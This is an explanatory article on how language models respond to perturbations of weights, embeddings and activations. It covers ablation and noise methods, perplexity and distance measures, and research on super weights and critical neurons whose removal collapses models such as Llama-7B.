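# How language models respond to changes in their weights and embeddings

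## Weights, embeddings and activations in a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. The computation depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values come from training on a very large body of text. To learn how these numbers produce the model's behaviour, researchers often change some of them and compare the output before and after. The effects of these changes, called perturbations, vary widely. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights, and the model stopped producing coherent text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to every weight at once, and many of the noisy copies of larger models matched or beat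 the original on a given task.

### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that apply the same kind of layer many times. Details differ between models, so the description here follows the Llama family, whose design many later open models use. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for this design.

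A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model looks up each token in a table and retrieves its embedding, a learned vector that in Llama-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The embedding does not depend on context, so in the unfinished text "Summer is hot. Winter is", a test case from Yu and colleagues, the word "is" enters the model as the same vector both times.

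From here on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, and each component of the model adds its output to it (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer has two such components, an attention block and a feed-forward block, so Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, has 64 blocks.

The attention block carries information from one position to another. For each position, it computes three vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update the last "is", the block multiplies the query at that position with the keys of all positions up to and including it, turns the resulting scores into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. Another matrix converts the sum into a vector that can be added to the residual stream. Information about "Summer", "hot" and "Winter" can reach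 the last "is" only through attention. Each attention block does this computation many times in parallel, in units called heads.

The feed-forward block treats each position separately. Two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, each expand the 4,096 numbers into 11,008 intermediate ones. The block passes the gate's results through a smooth curve called SiLU and multiplies the two lists number by number. A third matrix, the down-projection, brings the product back to 4,096:

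F(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

where ⊙ stands for multiplication number by number. A single weight in row j and column k of the down-projection multiplies intermediate number k, and the product goes into coordinate j of the residual stream. Setting the weight to zero removes that product and, at that point in the network, nothing else. How much goes missing depends on the intermediate number as well as on the weight. A large weight that always multiplies numbers near zero contributes almost nothing, while a modest weight on a very large intermediate number can contribute a great deal.

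Before each block the model normalises the vector: it divides the vector by its length and multiplies by a constant, so that every block gets input of the same overall size. Only the copy that enters the block goes through this step. If h is the residual stream at some position, and F is the block, the update is

h_next = h + F(norm(h))

Nothing in this formula shrinks or overwrites h. Applied 64 times, it gives a plain sum:

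h_final = embedding + output of block 1 + output of block 2 + … + output of block 64

Whatever one block adds therefore stays in the stream until a later block adds its opposite. Sun and colleagues found models in which an early block adds extremely large values to a few coordinates, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of matching size and opposite sign.

A contribution can stay in the sum but lose its influence, because the next block works on a normalised copy. For example, a stream with only two coordinates, (3, 4), normalises to about (0.85, 1.13). If a block adds 100 to the first coordinate, the stream becomes (103, 4), which normalises to about (1.41, 0.05). The second coordinate of the stream is still 4, but the next block receives about a twentieth of the value it would have received before. Multiplying the whole stream by ten doesn't change what the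 next block computes, but that block's output then counts for less in the sum.

After the last block, the model normalises once more and multiplies by an output matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For the text about summer and winter, Yu and colleagues report that the intact Llama-7B gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%.

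### What a change to each kind of number reaches

A weight inside a block is used at every position of every text. Changing it changes the model itself, and the change remains until someone reverses it.

The entries of the embedding table are also numbers fixed by training, but changing them affects far fewer texts than changing the weights does. Changing the embedding of "Winter" affects the model's output on every text that contains that token and on no others, except in models that use the same table as their output matrix. In those models, the change also alters the score of "Winter" as a possible next word, whatever the text.

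An activation is a number or vector that the model computes while processing a particular input. For example, the residual stream at the last "is", after layer 10, is an activation. Overwriting it affects only that run, and within the run only the later blocks, at that position and those to its right. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares editing parameters to very precise brain surgery, and describes editing activations as temporarily changing how one component responds.

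The line between the temporary and the permanent disappears when the same activation change happens on every run. Many neural networks have biases, which are weights that the network adds to a result without multiplying them by any input. In Jurafsky and Martin's version of the feed-forward block there are two of them, b1 and b2:

FFN(x) = ReLU(x·W1 + b1)·W2 + b2

where ReLU is a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer ends by adding this output to the residual stream. Suppose an experimenter now adds a fixed vector v to the stream at the end of the layer, at every position and for every input. The stream becomes

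h + ReLU(x·W1 + b1)·W2 + (b2 + v)

which is exactly what the model would compute if nobody had touched its activations and the bias had been b2 + v from the start. No input could distinguish the two. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, accordingly call the vectors that they train and add at the end of each layer "layer-wise biases", and they leave all the original weights alone.

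A vector is not equivalent to a bias if the experimenter adds it only at some positions, or only while the model writes its answer. It also matters where in the model the experimenter adds the vector, because there may be no bias there to edit. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, examined 18 open models and found no bias at the output of any layer or feed-forward block. Thirteen of the models have no biases anywhere, and the other five have them only on queries, keys and values. In these models, adding a constant vector at the end of a layer amounts to giving the model a new bias.

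A model's existing biases cannot replace a constant vector added to the stream at the end of a layer. Changing a query bias alters the attention shares differently for each text. Changing a value bias comes closer, because the shares sum to one and the attention block's output therefore shifts by the same vector everywhere. But that vector enters the stream halfway through the layer, and the feed-forward block then responds to it in a way that depends on the rest of the stream. Gröger and colleagues prove that, when normalisation comes before each block, as is standard, no change to a layer's attention weights or biases can reproduce the effect of adding a constant, nonzero vector at the end of that layer. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) points out that, during training, the learning signal for a bias inside a block first passes through the block's own function,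 so the bias learns differently from a vector added to the stream, even at the same layer.

The same push can also have different effects on different texts. Gröger and colleagues show this with the chain rule. For a small push, the effect on the output is the push multiplied by a matrix of sensitivities that depend on the text. Normalisation alone can produce this difference. Adding (1, 0) to a stream of (0, 1) turns its direction by 45 degrees, while adding it to (0, 10) turns it by less than 6 degrees.

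### Perplexity

To compare a damaged model with the original, researchers need a number for how well each predicts text. The usual one is perplexity. The experimenter runs the model over a fixed text, notes the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative logarithm of each probability (the loss), averages the losses and exponentiates the average:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token) )

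Suppose the text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, their average is 1.15, and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. A shorter way to get the same number is to multiply the four probabilities to get 0.01, invert that to get 100, and take the fourth root.

Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor scores 1. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives every correct token a probability of 1/32,000, so its perplexity is 32,000 on any text. A model that confidently puts its probability on wrong tokens can have a perplexity higher than the size of its vocabulary.

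Removing one weight from Llama-7B raised its perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 5.67 to 1,211. The typical probability it gave the correct token (the geometric mean, which is the inverse of perplexity) fell from about 18% to less than 0.1%. The model was useless for writing, but its predictions were still much better than assigning every token in the vocabulary equal probability, so some of what it had learned about which words are common must have survived.

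In an explainer on perplexity, Sebastian Raschka warns that scores are comparable only when the tokeniser, the text and the amount of preceding context are the same. Perplexity also does not directly measure factual accuracy or reasoning. Because it is an average, it does not show whether a model got much worse at one prediction or somewhat worse at all of them. In the four-token example, cutting the 0.8 to 0.0008 and leaving the other three probabilities unchanged raises the perplexity from 3.2 to 17.8. Cutting all four probabilities to between a fifth and a sixth of their values also raises it to 17.8.

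### What "unpredictable" can mean

A language model is a fixed calculation, so anyone who has the weights can change one, run the model again and see the result. It is difficult to predict the result without running the model. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can read out every parameter and record every activation, but they still cannot use these numbers to predict the response to a new prompt. Such a prediction can be wrong in four respects, and getting one right does not ensure getting the others right.

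It may be unclear which parts of a model matter, and the size of a weight is a poor guide. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, used size to pick out candidate weights in five models, and removing them had no measurable effect. Critical positions identified from activations can be very stable, however. In the small model OLMo-1B, the same nine weight positions produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 texts tested.

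A researcher may know that a weight is important without knowing whether removing it will double the perplexity or multiply it by a thousand. The size of the effect also depends on the metric. When Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the handful of critical weights in OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Choosing the most probable of four answers is evidently much easier for a damaged model than predicting running text.

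A model whose perplexity has risen may produce random characters, repeat itself endlessly, or write fluent but false sentences. When Llama-7B's critical weight was removed, its most probable next word in the sentence about winter was "the", at 9.0%, rather than "warm" or the name of another season. Nothing about the missing weight's position or value suggested that the model would drift towards common function words.

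Finally, the same change can affect some tasks or inputs and not others. Gan and Isola tested 500 random perturbations on seven tasks, including arithmetic, programming, story writing and chemistry. They found that a perturbed copy of the model that improved on one task tended to get worse on others, and that this pattern was stronger in larger models. An average over the seven tasks would hide most of this, so a researcher could correctly predict the average for all 500 copies and still not know which copy had become better at chemistry.

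## How perturbation experiments are designed

Experimenters set one weight to zero to answer different questions than when they add noise to all of them. In each experiment, they choose how to change the weights or embeddings, what to compare the changed model with, and how to measure the difference. A poor choice in any of these can produce a surprising result or hide one.

### Changing weights

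For additive noise, the experimenter draws a number ε for every weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1, scales it by a small constant σ, and adds it:

w′ = w + σ·ε

Gan and Isola measured how often random changes help a model, using changes with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.001. A computer can regenerate all the changes from a single integer, the seed, so researchers don't need to store the perturbed copies of the model.

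How far the output moves depends on the length of the input vector as well as on σ. When a matrix multiplies a vector x, each output coordinate is a sum of weights times coordinates of x, and the noise adds σ·Σ ε_k·x_k to it. The draws ε_k are independent, so the standard deviation of this added term is σ times the length of x. Normalisation gives the coordinates a mean square of 1, so a normalised vector of 4,096 coordinates has length √4096 = 64 (ignoring the learned scaling that many models apply afterwards). With σ = 0.001, each output coordinate therefore typically shifts by 0.001 × 64 = 0.064. If the weights had a typical size of 0.02 and no particular relation to x, the output coordinate itself would typically be about 1.28, and the noise would be 5% of that.

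The down-projection in a feed-forward block receives intermediate values that have not gone through this normalisation. At a position where they form a vector of length 640, the same σ shifts each output coordinate by 0.64. Using one σ for the whole model therefore makes it hard to separate the amount of noise from the sensitivity of each part, and the results depend partly on how the noise is distributed. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) scaled the noise separately for each matrix, according to the matrix's role and estimated sensitivity, but otherwise followed Gan and Isola's procedure. With 100 noisy copies of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the best 25 of which voted on each answer, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 74.2%, compared with 68.4% under uniform noise.

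Multiplicative noise changes each weight in proportion to its size:

w′ = w·(1 + σ·ε)

Multiplicative noise leaves weights of zero unchanged and moves large weights most, so a few large weights may cause the whole effect. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) applied this noise one layer at a time to a model that names pictures, and compared its errors with those of people who had lost language after a stroke. They preferred noise to zeroing because it is graded and, in their view, preserves the statistical structure of the activations. It is doubtful that the noise preserves this structure at the strengths they used, with σ between 1.1 and 2.0. If σ is the standard deviation, the factor 1 + σ·ε is negative for 18% to 31% of the weights, which then change sign.

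Setting a weight to zero (w′ = 0) involves no randomness, but the size of the change equals the size of the weight, so removing a large weight is a stronger perturbation than removing a small one.

### Changing activations

To ablate a component, the experimenter overwrites its output A(x) on text x. The usual replacements are

zero ablation: 0

mean ablation: the average of A(x′) over many texts x′

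resample ablation: A(x′) for one other text x′

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates a component's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose an output is 5.1 on half of all texts and 4.9 on the rest. Mean ablation changes it by 0.1, but zeroing changes it by about 5, and later layers may depend on that average of 5 even though it carries no information about the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

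Zeroing can also change the length of the residual stream, and with it the number S by which the final normalisation divides. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on the correct token's logit when an attention head in the last layer loses its output and nothing but normalisation follows:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·(change in the head's own contribution)

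where S′ is the divisor after the ablation. If the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.2 of it, and S/S′ is 1.03, the change is 0.30 − 0.206, or about +0.09. The head was helping, and removing it raised the score. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases when they zeroed a head in the last layer of the small model Pythia-160M.

Averages have a different drawback, which is that they may be values no text produces. For example, a component that always outputs +1 or −1 may have an average of 0. Using a value from another text avoids this and lets the experimenter choose what to vary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the text "The Colosseum is in". Inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model processes the landmark, while inserting activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" tests where it stores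 the language. But whatever the two texts share stays in place, so a component that deals only with the shared part will appear not to matter.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does harm. It deletes information about the text, and it may also insert false information, or information that conflicts with the rest of the network's state. They call the second effect spoofing. To reduce it, they search for the constant a* that damages the model least:

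a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when a replaces A(x)

Every constant deletes the same information because none depends on the text, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing. In GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", a* did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage measured with the standard methods was therefore not caused by the loss of information.

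Sometimes the aim is to push an activation in a chosen direction d. Adding a vector usually changes the activation's length as well as its direction, which alters how much later blocks' outputs count in the residual stream. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, instead rotate the activation a by an angle α at constant length:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d⊥/|d⊥|

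where d⊥ is the part of d at right angles to a. Rotation also takes something away. At 60 degrees, only half of the original vector remains, so the output may change because the old content is weaker and not because of the new direction. The loss is the same for every direction at a given angle, which makes comparisons between directions safer than conclusions about one.

### Controls

If removing six selected weights ruins a model, the experimenter also needs to test removing six weights chosen at random. Most weights are small, so a stricter control also matches the selected weights in size. Subramanian and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they removed weights chosen only for their size and found that this did no harm.

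Random directions need more care, because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A uniformly random direction lies mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary. A direction for gender, computed as the average difference between activations on sentences with "he" and "she", has both a meaning and the statistics of real activations, while a uniformly random direction has neither. To separate the effects of meaning and statistics, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also average 30 differences between activations paired at random. The resulting direction inherits the covariance of real activations, meaning the way their coordinates vary together, but doesn't represent a common concept. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, draw random target points with the same mean and covariance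 as 32,000 real activations. Even synthetic points built to resemble real activations more closely do not behave quite like them.

A single draw of noise may be unusual, so experimenters repeat the test with many seeds. Yang and colleagues used 50. The average results of the odd-numbered and even-numbered seeds correlated above 0.998, so an average over 25 draws is stable, although a single draw can still be far from it.

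The best of many perturbed copies will also usually score higher on the questions used to choose it than on new ones. Suppose 1,000 copies would each get half of all possible questions right, and all are tested on the same 200 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, and if the copies' errors were independent, the best would score around 61%. On new questions it would fall back to 50%. Real copies make many of the same errors, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Gan and Isola therefore select copies on one set of questions and report accuracy on another, as do Yoshihara and Hamade.

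### What to measure

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures of capability, such as perplexity and accuracy, from measures of distance from the original model. A model can change a great deal while its capability scores stay the same. For example, the original model gave the tokens in the earlier four-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. If a perturbed copy gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, every probability has doubled or halved, but the perplexity is the same because the product of the probabilities is the same.

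Accuracy can also stay level while individual answers change. Dutta and colleagues compared models with versions whose weights had been rounded to save memory. Accuracy differed by at most about two percentage points, while up to 13.6% of answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two kinds of change nearly cancel because a model's first and second choices are usually closer when it is wrong, so its wrong answers change more easily. Under one four-bit rounding method, Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of its correct answers on a broad knowledge test and 13.2% of its incorrect ones, some of which became correct.

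A distance measure compares the two models' probabilities for the next token after the same text. If p and q are the probabilities from the original and the perturbed model, two common measures are

KL divergence = Σ p·log(p/q)

total variation = ½·Σ |p − q|

with both averaged over all positions. Suppose the original gives two possible tokens 0.6 and 0.4. If a perturbation makes them 0.5 and 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.02 and the total variation 0.1. If it makes them 0.4 and 0.6, the total variation doubles to 0.2, but the KL divergence quadruples to 0.08. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or noisy copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the most probable token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The number of changed tokens for a given square root of KL varied fourfold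 between models and texts, so KL figures from different studies are hard to compare. Neither measure shows whether the changes are for the worse, and a perturbation that improves a model also increases its distance from the original.

Free generation is the most demanding test because the correct answer has to beat every token in the vocabulary, rather than just the three or so alternatives in a multiple-choice list. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and gave it the same questions in both formats. Relative to the accuracy each format had to lose, the drop was 0.21 in free generation and 0.05 in multiple choice. Among questions that the damaged model could answer only from a list, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of about 152,000. That is near the top, but a model that always writes its most probable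 token would not produce it. The same explanation fits OLMo-7B, whose accuracy fell modestly while its perplexity rose enormously.

Free generation is harder to score. When asked for the date the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427" and the damaged model answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, although 1427 is in the 15th century. Gan and Isola warn that small changes in format can affect scores on their tasks, so a perturbation may raise a score without improving the reasoning behind the answers.

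### States the model never meets

During training, a model's later layers adapt to the activations that its earlier layers produce. A perturbation can push activations outside the range seen in training. Any strange output may then result from these unfamiliar activations and reveal little about what the changed component normally does.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding strong Gaussian noise to the embeddings of key tokens, and replacing those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a sharp peak around layer 16, suggesting that factual recall was concentrated there, but replacement produced a much weaker peak. In GPT-2 small, an attention head that normally helps with a task appeared to do harm under noise, because the noise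 had disrupted its usual attention pattern.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how an experiment can even confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. They construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of its three hidden units is active. The third unit computes

ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

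The natural inputs of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of the four activates the network's third unit. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A, as intended. But the only active unit is the third, which no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues also measured three common intervention methods on real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

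Taking replacement values from real texts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Some departures are harmless. If a matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to an activation h doesn't change W's output. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention departs from natural activations and repeat it in different contexts, since a change with no effect in one context may alter the output in another. They also added a penalty for unnatural activations to a method that searches for the directions encoding a variable. On synthetic data, the distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still worked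 more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out active hidden pathways.

Another remedy is to move activations along the curved region, or manifold, that they naturally occupy. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a method that does this instead of moving them in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), straight-line pushes produced predictions far from the intended distribution, while movement along a fitted curve kept them much closer. This result also supports the objection, because it shows that leaving the manifold can itself distort the output.

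The objection matters less when the claim is about the perturbed model itself. If a noisy copy answers more held-out questions correctly, it is a better model for that task, however unusual its activations. The objection is most serious for claims about how the original model works, and the best reply to it is to check whether later computation uses the altered state correctly. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained a model with seven billion weights to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal representation of one state without changing the written text. On two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same rank. When they kept the altered state and changed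 the next move, the answer changed to match, which could not happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

The same researchers found no such correspondence for two steering vectors, which are fixed vectors added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The vectors worked at 77 and 26 times the size of the median natural change, but had little effect when scaled to the size of a natural change.

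## Single weights whose removal destroys a model's output

### Outlier coordinates in BERT

Before 2021, researchers who removed weights from transformers mostly found that the models tolerated it well. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, reported an exception. They studied BERT and its relatives, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. In these models, normalisation comes at the end of each layer and acts on the residual stream itself. The layer then multiplies each normalised coordinate x̂ by a learned scaling factor γ and adds a learned bias β:

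y = γ·x̂ + β

Kovaleva and colleagues define outlier dimensions as the few coordinates where both γ and β are at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, has two of them, each with one γ and one β per layer, for a total of 48 weights. Setting all 48 to zero raised the average loss on missing words from 1.99 to 7.85, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Zeroing 48 weights from random coordinates instead gave an average loss of 2.00 over 1,000 draws.

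Zeroing these 48 parameters is a larger intervention than it sounds. If γ and β are both zero, y is zero for any text, so the experiment erased two coordinates of the residual stream at the end of every layer.

The size of the weights explains part of the damage. In BERT-base, erasing the two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing the same number of weights where the biases were largest raised it to 3.42. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the difference to the outliers occupying the same coordinates in layer after layer. Erasing them in only the first or only the last layer did little harm.

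Two published copies of BERT-base have outliers in different coordinates, so chance during training seems to determine where they form. In a smaller BERT that the researchers trained, an outlier began to form after about 50,000 training steps, around the time the loss began to fall. GPT-2, which continues a text as current models do, was harder to damage. Disabling its most sensitive coordinate raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

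### One number in LLaMA-2-13B

Two years later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect from a single weight. Llama models multiply each coordinate of the normalised copy that enters a block by a learned scaling weight. LLaMA-2-13B has 13 billion weights and uses 5,120 coordinates. When the researchers reset the scaling weight for coordinate 2100 at the entrance to layer 1 (counting from 0) to 1, its value before training, perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224.

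Resetting the weight for coordinate 2800 or 4200 in the same layer left the perplexity at 5.86, and so did resetting the one for coordinate 2100 one layer earlier. Multiplying the critical weight by four raised perplexity to 258, and multiplying it by ten raised it to 4,363. Both multiplications left the weight in place, so they show that the model depends on its value as well as its presence.

The reset raised the model's loss from 1.77 to 11.33, which is worse than the 10.37 that uniform guessing over LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would produce.

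*Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, states that the test text was Chinese. Meta trained LLaMA-2 mainly on English, so these perplexities are not comparable with those other studies measured on English Wikipedia. The damage also extended to English. When the researchers multiplied the weight by four and gave the model the words "Fudan University is located in", it continued with "Tertian, ancis located tet tet at tete".

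Zhang and colleagues also found that LLaMA-2-13B depends heavily on its two most sensitive coordinates, 2100 and 4743, but also on many others together. They ranked the rows and columns of the model's matrices by estimated importance and zeroed the highest-ranked one in each attention and down-projection matrix. Perplexity rose to 5,218, but only to 11 when they spared the two coordinates. When they zeroed ten rows or columns per matrix, sparing the two coordinates no longer helped, and perplexity rose to about 514,000.

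In another experiment, they zeroed the most important 1% of the weights in the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, and its perplexity on English text rose above four million. They then trained the damaged model on 2,000 samples of Chinese text, letting all weights change, and its English perplexity fell to 14.4, close to what it was when they removed the least important 1% instead. The model can hardly have relearned English from so little Chinese text, so most of what it had learned about English probably survived in the remaining weights, though the model could not use it until the training repaired the damaged part.

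### Super weights

Yu and colleagues traced this kind of fragility to single entries of the down-projection, which they call super weights. Removing the one in Llama-7B raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211.

Removing other large weights does far less damage. Zeroing 7,000 of the largest other weights in Llama-7B, including some larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered average accuracy on seven question-answering and text-completion tests from 70.1% to 69.2%. Removing the super weight alone lowered accuracy to 35.1%.

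Trying each of seven billion weights in turn would take far too long, but a single run of the model is enough to find candidates. Each output coordinate j of the down-projection is a sum over the intermediate numbers x_k:

y_j = Σ W_jk · x_k

Suppose a typical intermediate number is 0.1 and a typical weight is 0.02. Each product is then about 0.002, and 11,000 such products with random signs add up to about 0.2. If one intermediate number is 100 and the weight that multiplies it is 2, their product is 200, so y_j depends almost entirely on that one weight. To find such a weight, the experimenter records the largest input and the largest output of the down-projection in every layer and looks for a layer where both are extreme. In Llama-7B, this is layer 2, where the input spike is at intermediate number 7003 and the output spike is at coordinate 3968. The candidate is therefore the weight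 in row 3968 and column 7003. The experimenter sets it to zero and repeats the search until the spikes have mostly gone.

The output spike matters because it stays in the residual stream, where later layers depend on it.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have one to three super weights. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. When their developers further trained Llama-2 and Mistral to follow instructions, the super weights stayed at the same positions as in the original models.

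Their list also agrees with earlier work on LLaMA-2. The super weight in the 13-billion-weight model writes to coordinate 4743, one of the two that Zhao and colleagues singled out. In the seven-billion-weight model, it writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two outliers that Zhang and colleagues list. One group estimated importance during training and the other looked for spikes in a single run, so the match is good evidence that both found a real property of the models.

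### Replication, and whether every model has them

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the removal experiment in 2026 by zeroing previously published super weights in five models. They measured perplexity on WikiText-2 and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions.

| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
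| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and by more in OLMo-7B. Perplexity can become infinite if the computer rounds the probability of even one correct token down to zero.

Of the five models, only OLMo-7B kept most of its accuracy. One possible reason is that the replication zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for it. The ease of multiple choice cannot fully explain the difference, because all five models took the same test.

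In OLMo-1B, nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 texts, while the next most consistent position did so on only 63% of them. This consistency answers the objection that the original method might give misleading results because it used a single text. The nine positions are spread over layers 1 to 12, but Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, both in layer 1, and zeroing those two was enough to ruin it. No one has therefore shown that the model needs every position that produces a spike on all the texts.

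Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models. They base this on five models in which zeroing the two largest weights in the down-projections had no measurable effect: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, these weights were as large as 1.20, compared with 0.83 for the largest in OLMo-1B.

This result does not support their conclusion, because Yu and colleagues had already shown that a model can lose thousands of very large weights with little harm. To show that a model has no super weights, researchers would at least have to find its activation spikes, zero the weights responsible, and see no damage.

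### Critical neurons in newer models

Other work suggests that at least two of these five models do have critical parts. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights for what they call critical neurons. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a component outputs, and masking it means setting that number to zero. The critical neurons were mostly in the down-projection matrix. Masking one of this matrix's outputs has the same effect as zeroing the row of weights that produces it, including any super weight in that row.

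To find these neurons, the researchers added strong noise to the embeddings of a 30-token text, repeated this 100 times, and ranked all neurons by how much their values changed. They then masked one more neuron at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

Masking only four neurons was enough to destroy the output of the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.7 to 1.6 million in the smaller model and from 13.4 to 379,000 in the larger one. Removing the largest weights had done nothing to Llama-3.2 models of these two sizes. Llama-3.3-70B took seven masked neurons, so a large model is not necessarily much harder to damage. But a 32-billion-weight model based on Qwen took 28, and its perplexity then reached only 807.

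In Gemma-7B, masking three neurons raised perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, an average loss of about 50 nats per token. This too is far worse than uniform guessing, which would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size.

Qin and colleagues describe the collapse as a sudden transition that happens only when several neurons fail together. In a 70-billion-weight model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 74% after they masked one neuron, 46% after two, and 0.0005% after three. The drop is sudden, but masking neurons cumulatively cannot by itself show that all three are necessary, because masking the third alone might have caused most of the drop. They also write that removing super weights only reduces accuracy, while removing critical neurons destroys the ability to use language. The replication contradicts this, because removing a single weight made Mistral-7B's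 perplexity infinite.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. Removing a few particular experts can severely damage such a model. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B raised perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9 and cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 90% to 42%. Removing three random experts left both almost unchanged.

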